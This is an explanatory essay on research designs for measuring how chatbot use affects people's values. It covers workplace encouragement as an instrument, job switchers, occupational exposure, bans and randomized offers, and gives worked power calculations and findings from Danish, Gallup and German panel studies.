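The survey did not record when each person started using a chatbot, so the researchers used ChatGPT's launch as the starting date for everyone. This avoids the faulty comparisons that can arise when people adopt at different times, because the comparison group contains nobody who had adopted by the survey. But it hides when the effect began for each person, so a constant effect can seem to grow. Suppose AI raises a score by 0.10 as soon as people use it, and half the adopters start at the launch while the other half start one year later. The average effect among adopters is then 0.05 in the first year and 0.10 in the second.

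**Comparing workplaces.** About 43% of the workers had employers that encouraged chatbot use. Among firms employing people in the same occupation, measured firm characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement. Similar firms had often made different choices, though they may have differed in ways the registers do not record, such as the quality of their managers.

Total hours worked changed no differently in workplaces that encouraged AI use than in others, and the estimates ruled out effects larger than 2%. The researchers also followed people who had worked at the same workplace since before ChatGPT, including those who later left. People who like AI may move to employers that encourage it, so a values panel should likewise classify people by the employer they had before AI arrived.

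It also needs a reliable record of what that employer did, because people who are keen on AI may be more likely to notice that their employer encourages it. Humlum and Vestergaard checked workers' reports against those of their colleagues, and the findings on chatbot use and its reported benefits held up. Most general panels have only one member in each workplace, so they would have to ask the employer instead.

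### From encouragement to the effect of use

Many people use chatbots without encouragement, and some don't use them even with it. In an earlier version of the Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, put the share who had used a chatbot for work at 47% without encouragement and 83% with it. Comparing workplaces therefore gives the effect of encouragement, which is smaller than the effect of use if encouragement works only by getting more people to use AI. Researchers can convert one into the other:

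$$\text{Effect of use} = \frac{\text{difference in value change between workplaces}}{\text{difference in the share of people who use AI}}$$

Economists call this an instrumental variables estimate, and encouragement is the instrument. Suppose 80% of people use AI in workplaces that encourage it and 50% do in others, and that a value rises by 0.015 standard deviations more in the workplaces that encourage it. If encouragement changes values only by getting another 30 people in every 100 to use AI, those 30 account for the whole difference, so using AI raised the value among them by an average of 0.015/0.30, or 0.05 standard deviations.

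The result describes only these 30 people, not the 50 who would have used AI anyway or the 20 who don't use it even when encouraged. In Denmark, the gap between men's and women's use was 12 percentage points without encouragement and 5 with it, so women may make up a larger share of the people who use AI because of encouragement than of other users. The calculation also assumes that encouragement puts nobody off AI.

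This approach requires a very large sample. If scores correlate at 0.7 between waves, detecting a difference of 0.015 takes about 42,000 people per group, eleven times as many as detecting one of 0.05. A values panel with the size and encouragement rates of the Danish survey could detect an effect of AI use as small as about 0.08. A direct comparison of users with non-users could detect one of 0.03, but it would again rely on people's own choices about whether to use AI. Neither figure is adjusted for the clustering of people in workplaces.

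**Other routes from encouragement to values.** The calculation is valid only if encouragement changes values solely through AI use, a condition known as the exclusion restriction. Otherwise, the division magnifies the error. The table shows what happens to the estimate of 0.05 if part of the 0.015 has another cause:

| Change with another cause | Change left for AI use | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
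| 0 | 0.015 | 0.050 |
| 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.020 | −0.005 | −0.017 |

If better management raised a value by 0.005 standard deviations, the estimated effect of AI use would be 50% larger than the true effect. Researchers could not correct for this, because no panel could detect a change that small.

There is good reason to expect other causes. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, analysed surveys of more than 30,000 American employees in a Gallup panel from 2023 to early 2026. People who said their employer had communicated a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI at least a few times a week. They were also more likely to report meaningful feedback and trust in their leaders, so an employer with a clear strategy may simply be better managed.

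Even among people who rarely or never used AI, a clear strategy was associated with slightly higher engagement at work. When Makridis compared the same people over time, the difference for this group was 0.046 standard deviations, though only marginally significant. If researchers used a clear strategy as their instrument and divided by 0.27, this difference alone would make AI use appear to raise engagement by 0.17 standard deviations.

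Encouragement can also change people's tasks. In Humlum and Vestergaard's 2024 survey, some people who had never used a chatbot for work said chatbots had given them new tasks. This was about 5 percentage points more common where the employer offered AI training than where it did nothing. Among teachers who had not used chatbots, 10% reported extra work, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' AI use. A teacher who spends time checking homework for AI writing may come to care more about rules without using a chatbot herself.

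People who would have used AI anyway may use it more when their employer encourages it. In the 2025 version of the study, daily use was 8% without encouragement and 21% with it. If the 50 existing users in every 100 change by an extra 0.01 because they use AI more often, they account for 0.005 of the 0.015, and the effect on the 30 new users is 0.033 rather than 0.05. The whole change is due to AI, but 0.05 overstates the effect of starting to use it.

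One possible check is to compare non-users in encouraging workplaces with non-users elsewhere. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the two groups' earnings developed similarly. This check would be less convincing in a study of values, because people who avoid AI despite encouragement may be unusually independent or cautious. A better check is to look at employees who can hardly use AI in their work. If the values of a firm's drivers change as much as those of its office staff after the firm starts to encourage AI, the cause is more likely to be a new manager or a general change in the firm than chatbots.

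### Following people from one employer to another

Makridis also examined people who changed jobs, because they experience two employers that may treat AI differently. He asked whether frequent AI use went together with better outcomes when the employer had a clear strategy. The table shows how much higher or lower the score associated with frequent use was with a clear strategy than without one, in standard deviations:

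| Outcome | All employees, pooled | Same people over time | Job switchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.213 | +0.064 | +0.153, imprecise |
| Burnout | −0.074 | Close to zero | −0.234 |
| Job satisfaction | +0.144 | Positive, but not distinguishable from zero | +0.220 |

The pooled estimates mix differences between people with changes within each person. When Makridis compared each person only with themselves over time, the estimated association between AI use and engagement shrank by 70%. Much of the pooled association therefore probably reflects lasting differences between people, such as enthusiastic people using AI more and judging their employers more kindly.

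However, random error may explain some of the drop. If somebody carelessly reports weekly use in one survey and monthly use in the next, the regression treats this as a real change, which shrinks the estimate. The regression also assumes that stopping reverses whatever starting did. Between consecutive surveys, 13.5% of people began using AI and 5.5% stopped, counting anyone who used it once a year or less as a non-user.

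The estimates for job switchers are much larger. Among people who changed jobs, frequent AI use without a clear strategy was associated with burnout 0.272 standard deviations higher than rare or no use. With a clear strategy, the difference was only 0.038 (0.272 − 0.234), not counting the strategy's own association with burnout. The estimates for engagement and satisfaction were also larger than in the comparison of the same people over time.

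This doesn't make them more trustworthy. They come from only about 3,500 to 3,800 observations. The panel doesn't record people's employers, so Makridis inferred a job change whenever someone's reported time with their employer fell by more than a year. He restricted the analysis to two waves either side of the change.

A new employer also brings a new boss, new colleagues, different tasks and perhaps better pay. People often leave a job because they are exhausted, and many would have felt better in time anyway. The people who recover most may be those who find a well-run employer, which is also more likely to have a clear AI strategy. Makridis acknowledges that job changes are not random and does not claim to show cause and effect. Even if people had been assigned to employers at random, they would still have chosen how much to use AI.

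A values panel could improve on this design by using other job switchers as the comparison group. Suppose self-direction rises by 0.06 among people who move from an employer that ignores AI to one that encourages it, and by 0.05 among people who move between two employers that ignore AI. Most of the change then comes from having a new job. The remaining 0.01 could be due to AI or to other differences between the new employers.

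Researchers could also study people who had little choice about leaving a job, for example because their workplace closed. These people would still choose their next employer, though, and losing a job may itself change what people value. Studying employees who stay in their jobs while a new owner introduces AI would be better, although a takeover usually brings other changes too.

### Exposure through occupation

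Researchers can also compare people by occupation instead of by whether they chose to adopt AI. Accountants have more opportunities to use AI than roofers, and most accountants chose their occupation long before chatbots existed.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-Being*, Giuntella, König and Stella (2023) applied this idea to German Socio-Economic Panel data from 2000 to 2020, before ChatGPT. In 2020, workers in the panel reported how often they used five kinds of digital system at work, such as systems that process language or images. The researchers calculated the share of workers in each occupation who used at least one weekly, and classified occupations above the median as highly exposed. They took 2015 as the starting date because AI began to spread among German firms around then.

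They assigned each worker to the first occupation the panel recorded, even if the worker later moved to another. They also included only people who started work before 2000. This prevents workers from selecting into the exposed group by changing occupations. Suppose a nurse who is becoming more ambitious retrains as a programmer in 2017 because AI attracts her. Her growing ambition would count towards the change among exposed workers if researchers classified her by her current occupation, but classifying her by her first occupation keeps her in the comparison group.

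The original choice of occupation is still not random. People who became programmers in the 1990s probably differed from people who became nurses, and their values may have developed differently since. The method therefore still depends on the parallel trends assumption, and Giuntella and colleagues found no sign that wellbeing in the two groups had diverged before 2015. Because the sample is restricted to people who started work before 2000, the results apply only to middle-aged and older workers.

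The two versions of the study reached different conclusions. In the 2023 working paper, life satisfaction among exposed workers fell by about 0.04 standard deviations relative to others after 2015. Their job satisfaction fell too, and they worried more about job security and money. *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, Konig and Stella, 2025) found no sizeable harm to wellbeing or mental health. If anything, exposed workers' health improved, perhaps because their jobs became less physically demanding.

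Both versions cover the same panel and years and use the same general design, so the earlier finding of harm evidently depended on narrower choices in the analysis. An effect of 0.04 is close to the size researchers would look for in a values panel. They should therefore fix the definition of exposure and the starting date in advance, as with the adoption threshold.

**Working in an exposed occupation is different from using AI.** In the working paper, 62% of workers counted as highly exposed, but for each kind of system only 20% to 30% of respondents had ever used it. Comparing more and less exposed occupations therefore understates the effect of use. If 40% of people in exposed occupations use AI and 15% in others do, an effect of 0.05 on users produces a difference between the two groups of 0.25 × 0.05, or about 0.013.

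Researchers could divide by 0.25 to recover the effect, as with encouragement, but the exclusion restriction is even harder to defend here. Occupations that use AI also differ from others in pay, job security and the chance to work from home. In 2020, the pandemic sent many office workers home while nurses and shop assistants kept going to work. If that changed the two groups' values differently, researchers would mistake the difference for an effect of AI.

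This design has the great advantage of not requiring anyone's history of AI use. It needs only a panel that recorded people's values over time and their occupations before November 2022, plus an outside estimate of how useful AI is in each occupation. The German GESIS panel mainly lacks data on AI use, so it might be suitable if it recorded occupations in enough detail.

The sample would still be small for this purpose. Suppose 5,000 people divide equally between exposed and other occupations, scores correlate at 0.7, and researchers average three waves before ChatGPT and three after. The smallest difference they could reliably detect between the groups is 0.035 standard deviations. If AI use differs by 30 percentage points between the groups, that corresponds to AI use changing scores by 0.12 standard deviations. The real minimum would be higher, because some panel members don't work, others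 have left, and people in the same occupation may change together.

### Schools, national schemes and bans

A school or university that gives all its students an AI account makes the same kind of decision for them as an employer makes for its staff. If schools receive accounts in different years, researchers can compare students whose schools already have them with students whose schools are still waiting. The comparison is most convincing if the education authority sets the order by lottery. If head teachers volunteer their schools, the first to receive accounts may be those with the most ambitious staff or the richest parents.

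Researchers would have to measure students' values before the school issues the accounts, and preferably before it announces them. General panels are unlikely to include enough students from any one school, so they would probably need a new survey.

The main difficulty now is that most students already use AI. If 90% of them do, as among young Swiss adults surveyed in 2026, even a scheme that persuaded all the others to start would raise use by only 10 percentage points. An effect of 0.05 on new users would then produce a difference of only 0.005 between schools, which would take about 380,000 students per group to detect. A study of school accounts would be more informative about how students use AI, such as whether those given a tutoring system use it instead of doing the work themselves.

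National schemes that give everyone access at the same time leave no comparison group within the country. Researchers could use a neighbouring country for comparison, but an election or a recession in either country might change values too. Schemes with an age limit are more promising. If a scheme covers only people under 20, researchers can compare those who had just turned 20 when it began with those who were about to. The two groups should be nearly the same apart from access, unless another rule, such as eligibility for a benefit, also changes at 20. But few panels have many members within months of a particular birthday.

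**Bans** reverse the comparison by stopping people from using AI when they otherwise would have. In the best-known example, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. Italians did not choose the ban, and few are likely to have expected it.

The ban is nevertheless a poor test of value change. Suppose 10% of Italians had been using ChatGPT and half of them got round the ban or switched to another chatbot. Use would have fallen by 5 percentage points. Even if a month without ChatGPT changed the values of those who stopped by 0.05 standard deviations, the average change across the population would be 0.0025 standard deviations. Detecting that would require value scores from just before and just after the ban for about 1.5 million people in Italy and as many in a comparison country.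 None of the large panels considered earlier covers Italy, and the Italian samples that Vecchione and his colleagues followed were far too small.

A ban by an employer can last longer, but many people ignore it. In Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 version, chatbot use at workplaces with a ban was still about a third of the baseline rate, and about 80% of the usual gap between men and women remained. Only about 6% of workers faced a ban. Bans were more common in work that involves confidential data or requires great accuracy, so researchers should compare people within the same occupation. They also need to ask about use at home, where an employee may discuss her personal life with the chatbot she can't use at work.

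### Letting chance decide

Researchers can also create variation in adoption by offering a random half of the panel a free AI subscription and some training. This does not require changing anyone's manager, tasks or colleagues. The training should be purely practical, because a course that praised independence or efficiency might influence values directly. Researchers would compare the change in values among everyone who received the offer, including people who ignored it, with the change among everyone who did not, and then divide the result by the difference in AI use between the two groups.

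The offer should go to people who don't yet use AI, since a free subscription would change little for those who do. But persuading non-users to use AI for a year may be hard, because most non-users in the 2025 Swiss survey did not intend to start.

Even if the offer raised regular use by 50 percentage points, a trial with 1,000 non-users in each group could reliably detect an effect of AI use only if it were at least about 0.19 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would require about 15,000 people in each group. The comparison group would also have to go without the offer throughout the study. Some of its members would start using AI anyway, which would reduce the difference in use between the groups and increase the number of people required.
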